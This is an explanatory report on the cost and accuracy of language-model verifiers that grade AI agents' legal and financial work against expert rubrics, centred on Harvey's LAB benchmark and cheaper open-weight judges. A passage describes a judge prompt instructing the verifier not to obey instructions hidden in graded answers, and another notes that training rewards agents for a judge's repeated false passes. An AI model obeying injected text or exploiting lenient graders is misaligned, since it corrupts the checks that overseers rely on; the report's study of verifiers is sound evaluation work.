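# What it costs to verify AI agents' work: frontier judges, batched criteria and open-weight verifiers

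## How is an AI agent's work checked against a list of criteria?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file reader or a code runner. Companies now give agents work that would take a professional hours, such as financial models, legal memos and research reports. Someone must then decide whether the result is good enough to use. People are slow and expensive at this, so developers often use a second language model, called a verifier or judge, to check the agent's output against a list of requirements that experts wrote beforehand. A careful check can cost more than the work it checks, and the cheaper versions miss different mistakes.

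Some work needs no such judge because code can check it, and software is the usual example. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of test tasks drawn from bug reports in popular Python projects. A fix passes only if the failing tests now succeed and the tests that already passed still do. Checks by code are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they are also brittle, because a program that looks for an expected string will reject a correct answer that is worded differently. Much professional work also has no single expected answer, since two lawyers could write excellent memos on the same deal with hardly a sentence in common.

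*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls such fields "semi-verifiable", meaning that parts of the work are plainly right or wrong, but checking them takes judgment. The paper's material comes from investment banking, where a task takes a banker five hours on average and produces spreadsheets, slide decks and documents. A verifier may have to check whether a formula carries through from one tab to another, or whether a chart matches its data.

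### Writing the criteria

When a task has no answer key, the usual approach is to break "good work" into small statements that are each true or false of the output. Each statement is a criterion, and the full list for a task is its rubric. The experts who wrote the rubrics for *PRBench* (2025), a collection of finance and law questions, followed three rules: a criterion covers exactly one thing, is objective enough that most readers would agree on whether a response meets it, and contains all the information a grader needs. Anthropic's developer guide *Define outcomes* gives "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" as an example of a usable criterion and "The data looks good" as an example of an unusable one.

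Rubric writers choose how finely to divide a task into criteria. The rubrics in *APEX-Agents* (2026), which covers banking, law and consulting, have about four criteria per task and include only what is essential to completing it. The rubrics by Dücker and colleagues have 67 to 128 criteria each and extend to details such as fonts and axis titles.

Even with good criteria, people sometimes disagree on the verdict. When two practising bankers independently judged the 2,464 criteria in the study by Dücker and colleagues, they gave the same verdict on 92.1%. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, removed the roughly 6% of criteria that they found ambiguous or impossible to check, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date attached. Their two groups of annotators still agreed on only 90.4% of the rest. In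 both studies a further review settled the disputed cases, so the final labels are better than either set alone, but a verifier that occasionally disagrees with them is doing no worse than a careful professional.

### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. The main example here is LAB, a benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) introduced it in May 2026. LAB has 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice and more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. Each task imitates an assignment from a partner to a junior lawyer. The agent gets an instruction of about fifty words and a folder of client documents, some of them irrelevant, and has to produce work that a partner could review.

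One of the tasks concerns the fictional purchase of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. Many commercial contracts contain a change-of-control clause, which gives the other party rights, such as ending the contract or withholding consent, if the company changes owners. A buyer wants to know about these clauses before paying. The agent must review the contracts and an internal memo for such provisions and write a comprehensive report for the deal team, according to the instruction Artificial Analysis reproduced in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). The folder holds eight important contracts among other papers, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan.

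Harvey planted nine legal issues in these documents, so it knew in advance what a complete memo had to contain. The rubric has 57 criteria, four to nine for each issue, covering the facts, the severity rating, the money at stake and the recommended action. Some are simple, such as whether the memo reports that a licence from a company called Pinnacle becomes non-exclusive after a change of control. Others take more work, such as whether the memo adds up the total financial exposure or reconciles the different definitions of "change of control" across the contracts.

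LAB counts a task as complete only if every criterion passes, a rule that Harvey calls all-pass grading. Grupen and colleagues argue that, to a client, a report that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the economics of the deal, force the lawyers to redo the analysis, or come to light after closing. On Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a leaderboard that uses LAB's private test tasks, the best model on 19 November 2026 met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks.

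Harvey has a commercial interest in how people measure legal AI. The journalist Bob Ambrogi points out on LawSites that the tasks reflect one vendor's choices about what counts as good legal work, and that only part of the dataset is public. He does not think this makes the benchmark unreliable. Harvey's choice of criteria matters less for a study of verifiers than for a ranking of agents, because a verifier only has to apply the criteria it is given.

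### One criterion, from memo to verdict

Suppose the agent has finished its Crestview memo and saved it as a Word file. A grading program extracts the text, takes the first criterion from the rubric, which is about the Pinnacle licence, and sends both to the verifier in a prompt. *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents* (Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in LAB, where the verifier receives the agent's output and one criterion and returns one verdict.

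The wording of such prompts varies, but *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on writing rubrics with language models, includes a complete one. The verifier receives the task, one criterion and the answer. It must judge only that criterion, add no requirements, and go by what the answer does, regardless of any claims it contains about itself. If the answer contains instructions, the verifier must grade them as text and not obey them. It then writes a short reason before PASS or FAIL, so that it analyses the text before settling on a verdict.

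The memo should pass if it says that Crestview's exclusive rights under the Pinnacle licence become non-exclusive when the company changes hands. If it says only that the licence "contains change-of-control language that may affect exclusivity", it should fail, because it never states what happens to the rights. A hasty verifier could easily pass this second version because it is on the right subject.

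Peng and colleagues give an example of this kind of slip, condensed from a real case. A coding assistant had a hidden instruction never to reveal passwords and never to mention the rule itself. A user asked for a secret key, and the assistant refused, citing the rule. The criterion required the assistant not to quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The verifier passed the response because the assistant had kept the key secret, which was true but irrelevant to the criterion.

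The Pinnacle criterion includes the correct answer, so the verifier only has to check whether the memo states it, without opening the licence or knowing any contract law. This is much easier than writing the memo, which is one reason to hope that a cheaper model can do it.

The verifier's judgment depends on what the grading program gives it. Some LAB criteria concern edits to a contract, and Vals AI found that the program dropped Word's tracked changes when it read the files, so the judges could not see which text the agent had inserted or deleted. Vals AI fixed the bug. Other designs avoid converting files. For example, Dücker and colleagues built a verifier that is itself an agent and opens the spreadsheets and slides in their original formats.

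### How many calls, and to which model

After the Pinnacle criterion the program moves on to the next, and sends the whole memo again. This is per-criterion judging, and for Crestview it takes 57 calls. The alternative is batched judging: the program sends the memo once, with all 57 criteria, and the verifier returns 57 verdicts in a single reply. Anything in between is possible too, such as three calls with 19 criteria each. The number of criteria in one call is the batch size. (Some AI companies also sell a discounted overnight service under the name "batch", which is a different thing.)

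Whoever runs the check also has to pick a model. A frontier model is one of the strongest available at the time, and users can normally access it only through a paid interface. Smaller models and many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost less.

Batching criteria and using a cheaper model both lower the bill, since providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. As Trivedy and colleagues point out, batching reduces the number of tokens and a cheaper model reduces the price of each one, so the two savings multiply. Both may also change the verdicts. A verifier given 57 criteria at once has to keep track of the whole rubric instead of checking for one thing, and a weaker model may miss the difference between a memo that discusses a point and one that makes it.

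### Counting the errors

Researchers test whether a cheaper verifier is good enough by comparing its verdicts with reference labels. These labels may come from people, such as the bankers in the study by Dücker and colleagues, or from another model. Trivedy and colleagues used verdicts from Claude Opus 4.7, a frontier model from Anthropic, which judged one criterion at a time. When the labels come from a model, an "error" is only a disagreement with that model, which also makes mistakes.

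Take an invented example with 1,000 criteria, of which 800 pass and 200 fail according to the reference.

| | Reference: pass | Reference: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier: pass | 760 | 30 | 790 |
| Verifier: fail | 40 | 170 | 210 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Agreement is the share of all criteria on which the two verdicts match, here (760 + 170) / 1,000, or 93%. The false-pass rate is the share of criteria with a reference verdict of fail that the verifier passed, here 30 / 200, or 15%. The false-fail rate is the share of criteria with a reference verdict of pass that the verifier failed, here 40 / 800, or 5%.

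The false-pass rate, 15% in this example, is easy to confuse with the share of the verifier's passes that are wrong, which is 3.8% (30 of 790). That share depends heavily on the failure base rate, which is the percentage of criteria that the outputs fail according to the reference. Here the base rate is 20%.

Agreement depends on the base rate as well:

agreement = 1 − (base rate × false-pass rate) − ((1 − base rate) × false-fail rate)

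With the numbers above, that is 1 − (0.2 × 0.15) − (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.93. When failures are rare, a verifier can miss most of them and lose little agreement. In the banking data, 66.3% of the criteria pass, so a verifier that passed everything would be right 66.3% of the time and catch no failures, as Dücker and colleagues note. With an agent as good as the current leader on LAB, the same verifier would be right about 96% of the time.

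Two verifiers with the same agreement can also make different types of error. Suppose a second verifier makes 60 false passes and 10 false fails on the same 1,000 criteria. Its agreement is again 93%, but its false-pass rate is 30%, double that of the first. Their balanced accuracy differs, at 90% for the first verifier and 84.4% for the second. This measure is the average of the share of true passes and the share of true fails that a verifier gets right.

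A verifier that wrongly passes work is usually worse than one that wrongly fails it. In legal work, according to Trivedy and colleagues, a failed criterion can go to a person or a stronger model for review, whereas a pass normally ends the checking. Wrongly failing the Pinnacle criterion takes up a few minutes of a lawyer's time, but wrongly passing it may lead the buyer to pay for exclusive rights that will end at closing. This assumes that someone reviews the fails. If nobody does, a false fail throws away good work, and under all-pass grading a single false fail is enough to fail the whole task.

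### What benchmarks, training and deployment need

In a benchmark, the verdicts add up to a score that people use to choose between models, so it matters most that the verifier treats all the models alike. A judge may favour the style of its own model family, and the usual precaution is to use several judges. In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (LAB), Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) graded each run with judges from more than one family and averaged the results. For its LAB leaderboard, Vals AI uses one judge from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Artificial Analysis uses a single Google model to judge its own version of LAB, after testing that model against a panel of frontier models. Vals AI warns readers not to compare the two leaderboards, which also differ in the software around the agent.

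Training takes far more verdicts. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts the same task several times, the verifier scores each attempt, or rollout, and the training procedure makes the behaviour behind the higher scores more likely. Harvey trained a legal model, Tenet, this way on tasks with about 50 criteria each. One epoch took more than 10,000 rollouts, or roughly half a million verdicts. The reward combined the share of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved, plus a bonus for a perfect score. After comparing several judges, Harvey chose the open-weight model Kimi 2.6 over heavier frontier models. Training relies on differences between attempts at the same task, so small grading errors matter most when scores are close. Harvey therefore had the judge regrade near-tied groups. A consistent false pass is harder to correct because the same judge will probably repeat it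 when regrading, and training then rewards the agent for the mistake.

The third use is checking agents that already work for customers. Anthropic sells a feature, *outcomes*, in which the developer supplies a rubric and a separate grader checks the agent's file against it. If the file falls short, the grader explains what is missing and the agent tries again, by default up to three times. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), this works "without a human needing to review each attempt". One customer, the writing tool Spiral, returns only the drafts that pass. A false pass here sends a flawed draft straight to the user, so the operator needs to know how many bad outputs get through, which average agreement does not measure.

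Deployed verifiers also have a harder task than LAB's in one respect. The issues in a real client's files weren't planted, so the criteria can't include the answers. The sample rubric in Anthropic's guide, for a company valuation, requires growth assumptions that are "explicitly stated and reasonable", and the verifier must judge what is reasonable for that company. Verifiers may therefore make more errors on this kind of check than LAB's error rates suggest.

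## What does a verification run cost, and what drives the cost?

Providers charge separately for the text a model reads (input tokens) and the text it writes (output tokens), and output tokens cost more. Claude Opus 4.7, the reference judge in the legal study by Trivedy and colleagues, costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to the *Prompt caching* page of Anthropic's developer guide. A verifier reads far more than it writes, so in the simplest set-up its bill depends mostly on how many times it reads the same document.

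### A formula for the bill

The rubric has N criteria, and each call to the verifier covers k of them. The agent's output, together with any instructions included in every call, has length L. Each criterion has length q, and the verifier writes o tokens about it, including its reasoning and verdict.

The verifier then makes N/k calls and reads the whole output in each one. It reads each criterion once and writes about it once:

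input tokens = (N/k) × L + N × q

output tokens = N × o

cost = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens

Suppose a memo and its instructions come to 15,000 tokens, each criterion to 50, and the reasoning and verdict on each criterion to 150. The rubric has 59 criteria, close to the average of 58.7 in the legal study. With one call per criterion, Opus 4.7 reads 885,000 tokens of memo and instructions and 2,950 tokens of criteria, and writes 8,850 tokens. The check costs $4.66, or $79 per 1,000 criteria. About 93% of that pays for rereading the memo and instructions.

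Putting k criteria in each call cuts the memo reading by 1 − 1/k. The reduction is 80% with five criteria per call, 90% with ten, and 98% with all 59. Small batches would therefore keep most of the saving if large ones turn out to make the verdicts worse.

Putting the whole rubric in one call cuts the number of calls 59-fold but the total cost only 15-fold, because the verifier still has to write 59 verdicts. In the example, the cost per 1,000 criteria drops from $79 with one criterion per call to $19 with five and $5.30 with the whole rubric. Trivedy and colleagues also report that batching made the same model "an order of magnitude" cheaper.

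### Caching the repeated reading

Prompt caching is another way to avoid paying full price 59 times for the same memo. The provider stores its processed form of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt starts with the same text. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store the text for five minutes and a tenth of the normal price for each later read.

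When each of the 59 criteria gets its own call, caching lets the first call store the memo and the other 58 reuse it. Storing the memo costs 1.25 times as much as a normal reading and each reuse costs 0.1 times as much, so the total is about 7 full readings instead of 59. This cuts the bill from $79 to $13 per 1,000 criteria, and the judge sees the same text. Caching also works with small batches. Five criteria per call would cost $7 per 1,000 criteria, not much more than the $5.30 for putting all 59 in a single call.

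The discount has grown on newer models. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists cached reads at a twentieth of the input price for Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2. On Fable 5.2, 59 separate calls therefore cost as much as 2.7 full readings. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists cached reads at a twentieth of the input price for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google also charges for storage by the hour. On a model that costs $2 per million input tokens, cached reads cost $0.20 per million and storage costs $4.50 per million tokens per hour, which is less than seven cents an hour for the memo.

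To get these savings, a grading program must put the memo before the criterion, because caching only applies to text at the start of the prompt. It should also send one call and wait for the reply to begin before sending the rest, because the cache becomes available only once the first response has started. If the program sends all 59 calls at once, none can use the cache, and every call may incur the 25% surcharge. Each use of the cache renews its five-minute lifetime at no extra charge.

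Trivedy and colleagues attribute the saving from batching to "repeated input token costs", but they do not mention caching, which also reduces those costs. In the example, separate calls on Opus 4.7 cost 15 times as much as batching if nothing is cached. With caching, they cost only 2.5 times as much, and on Fable 5.2 only 1.4 times. Caching therefore lets anyone who worries about the accuracy of large batches keep separate calls at a fairly modest extra cost.

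### Discounts for waiting

Providers also charge less for work that can wait. Anthropic takes 50% off input and output for requests that it may process later, on top of any caching discount. OpenAI also has a half-price tier, and for several models it takes 30% off background requests with a two-hour window and 40% off those with an eight-hour window. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the cheapest verifier in the legal study, halves all its prices outside peak hours, which *Models & Pricing* lists as 01:00–04:00 and 06:00–10:00 UTC on weekdays.

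A benchmark run can wait overnight. Training is less flexible because each model update depends on the scores from the previous round, and a customer waiting for a document will rarely accept a delay of hours.

Caching and the asynchronous discount together could bring 59 separate Opus 4.7 calls down to about $6.50 per 1,000 criteria, close to the full price of one large call. But the provider decides when to run asynchronous requests, so they may miss the cache. spinchange's *Anthropic prompt caching*, a set of unofficial notes on the company's documentation, gives hit rates of 30% to 98%. If every miss incurs the storage surcharge, the same calls would cost between $7 and $36 per 1,000 criteria. The hit rate is worth measuring on a small run before budgeting for a large one.

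### What the verifier writes

Once rereading the same input is cheap, output makes up most of the cost. In the example with one call for the whole rubric, the 150 output tokens per criterion already account for 71% of the bill.

Many current models also reason at length before they answer. Users pay for this reasoning even though they may never see it. Google, for instance, states that its output price includes "thinking tokens". The amount of reasoning, and therefore the cost of a request, can vary widely at the same price per token. According to the *OpenAI* listing on OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, GPT-6 Astra Pro is the same model as GPT-6 Astra, set to reason for longer, and a typical request costs several times more.

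If Opus 4.7 thinks for an extra 1,000 tokens about each criterion, the cost rises by $25 per 1,000 criteria, however the calls are arranged. The single large call then costs $30 instead of $5.30, and the uncached separate calls cost $104 instead of $79, so batching cuts the cost by a factor of 3.4 instead of 15. The model may reason less about each criterion when one call contains 59, which would restore some of the saving but could also make its verdicts less accurate.

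Asking the same question several times and taking the majority verdict also raises the cost of output. Three votes triple the output, though caching makes the second and third readings of the input cheap. On Opus 4.7, three votes on the whole rubric cost about $13.50 per 1,000 criteria, roughly the same as one round of separate cached calls. Judges from different companies cannot share a cache, so a panel of them costs the sum of their individual bills.

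### Harvey's $18,000 and $18

Harvey announced much larger savings from the legal study than the example suggests. It put the cost of verifying 3,200 rollouts at $18,000 with a frontier judge and $18 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model. DeepSeek was 18 times cheaper with one call per criterion and about 1,000 times cheaper with batching.

The costs per criterion in the table below are inferred from those round numbers, assuming that the 3,200 rollouts averaged 58.7 criteria each, as the 40 tasks in the study did. That makes about 188,000 criteria in total.

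| Verifier | 3,200 rollouts | One rollout | 1,000 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, one criterion per call | $18,000 | $5.63 | $96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, one criterion per call | $1,000 | $0.31 | $5.30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, whole rubric per call | $18 | $0.006 | $0.10 |

The frontier figure of $96 per 1,000 criteria, or 9.6 cents per call, is plausible. If the judge was Opus 4.7, that pays for about 19,000 input tokens and no output, or somewhat fewer input tokens and a short explanation. Harvey's outputs were probably a little longer than the 15,000 tokens in the example, or the judge wrote a little more.

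The factor of 18 is lower than the token prices would suggest. DeepSeek originally charged $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens for V4 Flash. Opus 4.7 costs 36 times as much for input and 89 times as much for output, so at equal token counts V4 Flash should have been at least 36 times cheaper. The most likely explanation is that V4 Flash used more tokens per verdict, since DeepSeek turns on its "thinking" mode by default. The study may also have run V4 Flash through another host at a different price.

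The saving from batching is harder to explain. Going from 18 times to 1,000 times cheaper implies that batching alone cut the cost by a factor of about 55, but the written study reports an order of magnitude. In the reconstruction, a DeepSeek call costs about half a cent whether it contains one criterion or 59. That could happen if the model reasoned for about as long over one criterion as over a whole rubric, so the cost depended on the number of calls. Harvey's figures may also be extrapolations that leave out most of the output.

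Trivedy and colleagues report that DeepSeek is 60 to 1,000 times cheaper than frontier verifiers. The factor of 60 may come from comparing batched DeepSeek with a batched frontier judge. If so, the frontier judge would cost about $5.75 per 1,000 criteria in batches, 17 times less than with separate calls. That saving fits both the phrase "order of magnitude" and the formula, so a planner should expect batching to cut the cost of a task like this by a factor of 10 to 20, and treat 55 as a best case.

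Even so, the overall cost difference is large enough to determine which experiments are affordable. At the reconstructed rates, the roughly 500,000 verdicts in one epoch of Tenet's training would cost $48,000 with the frontier judge and $50 with batched DeepSeek.

### Prices at the end of 2026

Most of the models in the legal study now have successors, so the next table applies the formula to the same 15,000-token memo and 59 criteria at recent prices. The first three columns of figures are in dollars per million tokens, and the last three are in dollars per 1,000 criteria. The Claude and GPT prices come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The DeepSeek price is the off-peak rate in a comparison by Yotta Labs (2026), a company that rents out computing power.

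| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Separate calls | Separate calls, cached | One call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 | 126 | 11.90 | 8.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 | 126 | 14.80 | 8.40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | 63 | 7.40 | 4.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 32 | 3.70 | 2.10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.60 | 2.35 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
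| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The most expensive arrangement costs about 1,200 times as much as the cheapest. All the rows assume 150 output tokens per criterion, so a model that reasons for longer will cost more than its row shows.

An open-weight model is no longer always the cheapest choice. Haiku 5.5, which is available only through paid services, has lower input and output prices than V4.1 Flash, although DeepSeek's cached reads are cheaper. But Haiku 5.5 may not be a good judge, since its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, was far too lenient in the legal study. Its low price also applies only to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Beyond that, every token costs five times as much, even if part of the prompt comes from the cache. A memo fits well under the limit, but the full record of an agent's steps may not.

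Prices also change quickly, and sometimes rise. By early September 2026 DeepSeek had raised the price of V4 Flash to $0.22 for input and $0.66 for output off-peak, and twice that at peak times. On 10 September it retired the model and introduced V4.1 Flash at lower rates (DeepSeek, 2026). For now, requests to the old name go to the new model. A team that had measured V4 Flash's errors and still used the old name would therefore be using a different verifier, possibly without noticing.

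Open weights give some protection against this, because other companies can keep running the old model. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* page lists the old model at $0.09 for input and $0.18 for output, or $0.05 and $0.09 for results within 24 hours. It also pays to compare hosts for the newer model. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* compares nine hosts and lists peak prices from $0.135 to $0.30 per million input tokens and from $0.42 to $1.20 per million output tokens.

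### Running the verifier on one's own hardware

A team that runs an open-weight verifier itself pays by the hour for computers, not by the token, so each verdict costs less when the computers are kept busier. Yotta Labs estimates that V4 Flash needs two Nvidia H200 chips, and that V4.1 Flash, which has 552 billion parameters, needs a machine with eight chips in practice.

Measurements of smaller models give an idea of the cost. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) tested eight shopping assistants, each with 20 to 35 billion parameters, on 160 simulated conversations apiece. The assistants ran on pairs of Nvidia H100 chips and used 53.3 chip-hours in total. Conversations averaged 417,000 tokens, nearly all of them input, so the chips processed about 10 million tokens per chip-hour.

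Assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour, the price is 20 cents per million tokens, about what DeepSeek charges for input to a much larger model. Self-hosting therefore doesn't necessarily save money, though a verifier could probably process tokens more cheaply than these assistants, which had to wait for the customer's replies. A verifier in a large training run can keep the chips busy because thousands of outputs are queued up, while one that checks a few documents a day would leave them mostly idle.

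### Compared with the work itself

Artificial Analysis measured what it costs to have an agent do a LAB task in the first place. In July 2026 the average cost per task ranged from $0.02 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to $18.90 for Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 completed the same share of tasks, but Opus cost about $8.20 per task and GLM about $1.30.

By the reconstruction above, a frontier judge called once per criterion costs $5.63 per output. That is 30% of the cost of Fable 5's work and 69% of Opus 4.8's, but more than four times the cost of GLM-5.2's and about 280 times the cost of Flash-Lite's. These ratios are rough because Artificial Analysis used its own agent software and a private set of 120 tasks, but they show why verification costs become more noticeable as agents get cheaper. Batched DeepSeek, at half a cent, would add less than 1% to the cost of GLM-5.2's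 work.

A verifier with few questions to answer is much cheaper relative to the agent. In the shopping study the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each conversation on up to eight separate scales, such as whether the assistant understood the request or made up product details. The same model played the customer. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde report the following average token counts per conversation:

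| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping assistant | 410,900 | 5,700 |
| Simulated customer | 253,800 | 3,200 |
| Judge | 79,000 | 11,200 |

The judge used about a fifth as many tokens as the assistant. If it had answered 59 questions in separate calls of 8,000 tokens each, roughly the size of its smaller calls, it would have used more tokens than the assistant.

The simulated customer and the judge together cost $0.59 per conversation, or $94 for a run of 160. The reported costs for the individual scales add up to about $60 per run, so the judge accounted for most of the bill despite using a quarter of the paid tokens. One reason is that it wrote more. At Sonnet 4.5's list prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, output was 12% of the judge's tokens but 41% of its cost. Caching probably explains much of the rest, since at full price the customer alone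 would have cost $0.81 per conversation, more than the reported total.

The most expensive scale, at $17.79 per run, covered invented facts. The judge had to list every concrete claim in the assistant's replies, and 23% of its tokens were output. The second most expensive, at $11.65, covered the assistant's use of tools. To save money, the researchers had a program accept any tool call that exactly matched the expected one, then send the judge all the remaining questions about a conversation in a single request. Code also checked prices, stock levels and the contents of the shopping cart without using judge tokens.

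## How close did cheaper verifiers come to a frontier judge on legal work?

Harvey's thousandfold saving comes from an experiment it ran with LangChain, which makes software for building and monitoring AI agents. Trivedy and colleagues reported in June 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with a frontier judge about as often as a second frontier model did. But DeepSeek also passed about one in nine of the criteria that the frontier judge had failed, and nearly one in six when it judged a whole rubric in one call.

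### The experiment

To produce legal work to grade, the researchers had an agent running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 attempt 40 of LAB's public tasks in corporate mergers and acquisitions, tax, start-ups and venture capital, and trusts and estates. The rubrics for these tasks contain 2,348 criteria. Claude Opus 4.7 judged each criterion in a separate call, and the researchers used its verdicts as the reference labels.

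Four other models then judged the same outputs: GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model judged them once with separate calls and once with the whole rubric in a single call, which gave eight sets of 2,348 verdicts to compare with Opus's.

GPT-5.5 matched Opus on 95.7% of the criteria, so the two frontier models disagreed on about 100 of them. DeepSeek matched Opus on about 96% with separate calls (roughly 94 disagreements) and 94% with batched ones (roughly 141). Every model agreed with Opus less often when it judged the whole rubric at once.

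Trivedy and colleagues suggest that 95.7% may be a reasonable upper bound for any verifier, because some criteria may be too loosely worded for two models to apply the same way. By that standard, DeepSeek with separate calls had no room left to improve. But GPT-5.5 is only one other model, and it may differ from Opus for reasons unrelated to the wording. A better ceiling would be how often Opus repeats its own verdict when asked again, which the study does not report.

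The cheaper models differ much more in their false-pass rates. With separate calls, DeepSeek passed 10.7% of the criteria that Opus had failed, while Haiku passed 48.4%, little better than chance. With batched calls, DeepSeek's rate rose to 15.6% and Haiku's fell to 34.7%. Haiku's overall agreement with Opus also fell, so its false fails must have increased by more than its false passes decreased. Batching made DeepSeek more lenient and Haiku stricter, so a team that tested batching on only one of them could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

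### How agreement hides false passes

Subtracting the earlier formula for agreement from 1 gives the formula for disagreement, with b as the failure base rate:

disagreement = b × false-pass rate + (1 − b) × false-fail rate

If Opus failed 10% of the criteria, Haiku's 48.4% false-pass rate would lower its agreement with Opus by less than five points. A verifier that missed almost half of all failures could therefore agree with Opus 95% of the time if it made no false fails. More generally, a verifier with 96% agreement can have a false-pass rate as high as 4% divided by the share of criteria Opus fails. That is 40% if Opus fails 10% of the criteria, and 80% if it fails 5%.

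Trivedy and colleagues define a false pass as "how often it passed a criterion that Opus failed", which could mean a share of the failed criteria or a share of all criteria. DeepSeek's 10.7% must be a share of the criteria that Opus failed, because every false pass is a disagreement with Opus and DeepSeek disagreed with Opus on only about 4% of all criteria.

Other studies use the second definition, so their numbers need converting. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three frontier judges with a majority of three lawyers on 341 criteria for legal research questions. It reports a "false positive" rate of 5.6% for GPT-5.4, which isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek's 10.7%. GPT-5.4's false positives and false negatives (7.0%) add up to its total disagreement of 12.6%, so both are shares of all criteria. The lawyers failed 32.3% of the criteria, so GPT-5.4's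 false-pass rate, as defined here, is about 17%.

### What the base rate could have been

Trivedy and colleagues do not report the share of criteria that Opus failed (b), but their figures imply that it was at most about 37%. False passes made up b × 10.7% of all criteria, and they cannot exceed total disagreements, which were about 4%.

Two other tests suggest that, below that limit, the base rate b is more likely to be between 10% and 30% than under 10%, although both used different agent software and tasks from the June study. When Artificial Analysis tested 28 models on its version of LAB in July, the best met 93.6% of the criteria and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite met 31.1%. Only four models met more than 90%, and Kimi K2.6 was not one of them. On the legal research questions, Drozdov and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 earned 75.3% of the available rubric points.

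The next table shows what DeepSeek's published figures imply at several base rates.

| Base rate | Criteria failed by Opus | False passes, separate calls | False-fail rate, separate calls | False passes, batched | False-fail rate, batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 117 | 13 | 3.6% | 18 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 235 | 25 | 3.3% | 37 | 4.9% |
| 20% | 470 | 50 | 2.3% | 73 | 3.6% |
| 30% | 704 | 75 | 1.1% | 110 | 1.9% |

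If Opus failed 10% of the criteria, about 25 of DeepSeek's 94 disagreements with it when using separate calls are false passes and 69 are false fails, so DeepSeek is mostly stricter than Opus. If Opus failed 30%, about 75 are false passes and 19 are false fails, so DeepSeek is mostly more lenient. The share of DeepSeek's passes that Opus would reject also rises from 1.2% to 4.4%. This share matters most to a firm that lets passed work through without further review, but readers can't calculate it because the study doesn't report how many criteria Opus failed.

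### The checklist prompt

Trivedy and colleagues also tried to lower DeepSeek's false-pass rate by changing its prompt. They set up an automated loop that examined where DeepSeek had disagreed with Opus, rewrote the prompt and tested it again. One common error was that DeepSeek passed an answer because it was related to the requirement, even though it did not satisfy every part of it.

The final prompt told DeepSeek to break each criterion into its parts, check them one by one, and be cautious if the information was unclear. For the earlier criterion about the Pinnacle licence, the parts might be whether the memo names the licence, identifies the change of control as the trigger, and states that the rights become non-exclusive. A memo that mentions only "language that may affect exclusivity" would meet the first two conditions and fail the third.

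The new prompt lowered DeepSeek's false-pass rate from 10.7% to 9.5% with separate calls and from 15.6% to 14.2% with batched calls. If Opus failed 235 criteria, that is only about three fewer false passes in each mode. Even at the highest possible base rate, it is only about ten fewer with separate calls and twelve fewer with batched calls.

The loop also used the same DeepSeek and Opus results that had revealed the errors, and the researchers do not mention using new tasks for the final test. Repeatedly adjusting a prompt against one set of answers tends to improve results on that set, but part of the improvement disappears on new material. With so few criteria, this effect could account for the whole gain.

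A third difficulty is that the study gives no false-fail rate for the new prompt. Telling a verifier to be cautious will usually make it fail more work, both good and bad, and a verifier that failed everything would have a false-pass rate of zero. At a base rate of 10%, three extra false fails among the more than 2,100 criteria the work met would cancel the gain in agreement. The cautious prompt may still be worthwhile where a person reviews the fails. Breaking a criterion into parts is sensible and fits the type of error the researchers found, but this test does not establish how much it helps.

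### Opus as the answer key

The study's reference labels come from Opus, so when DeepSeek passes a memo that Opus fails, the study counts a false pass even if a lawyer would accept the memo. When both models pass a memo, the study counts DeepSeek's verdict as correct even if a lawyer would reject the memo.

DeepSeek's accuracy by a lawyer's standard must still be within about four points of Opus's, in either direction. The two models disagreed on about 4% of the criteria when they judged each one in a separate call, and because every verdict is either a pass or a fail, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree.

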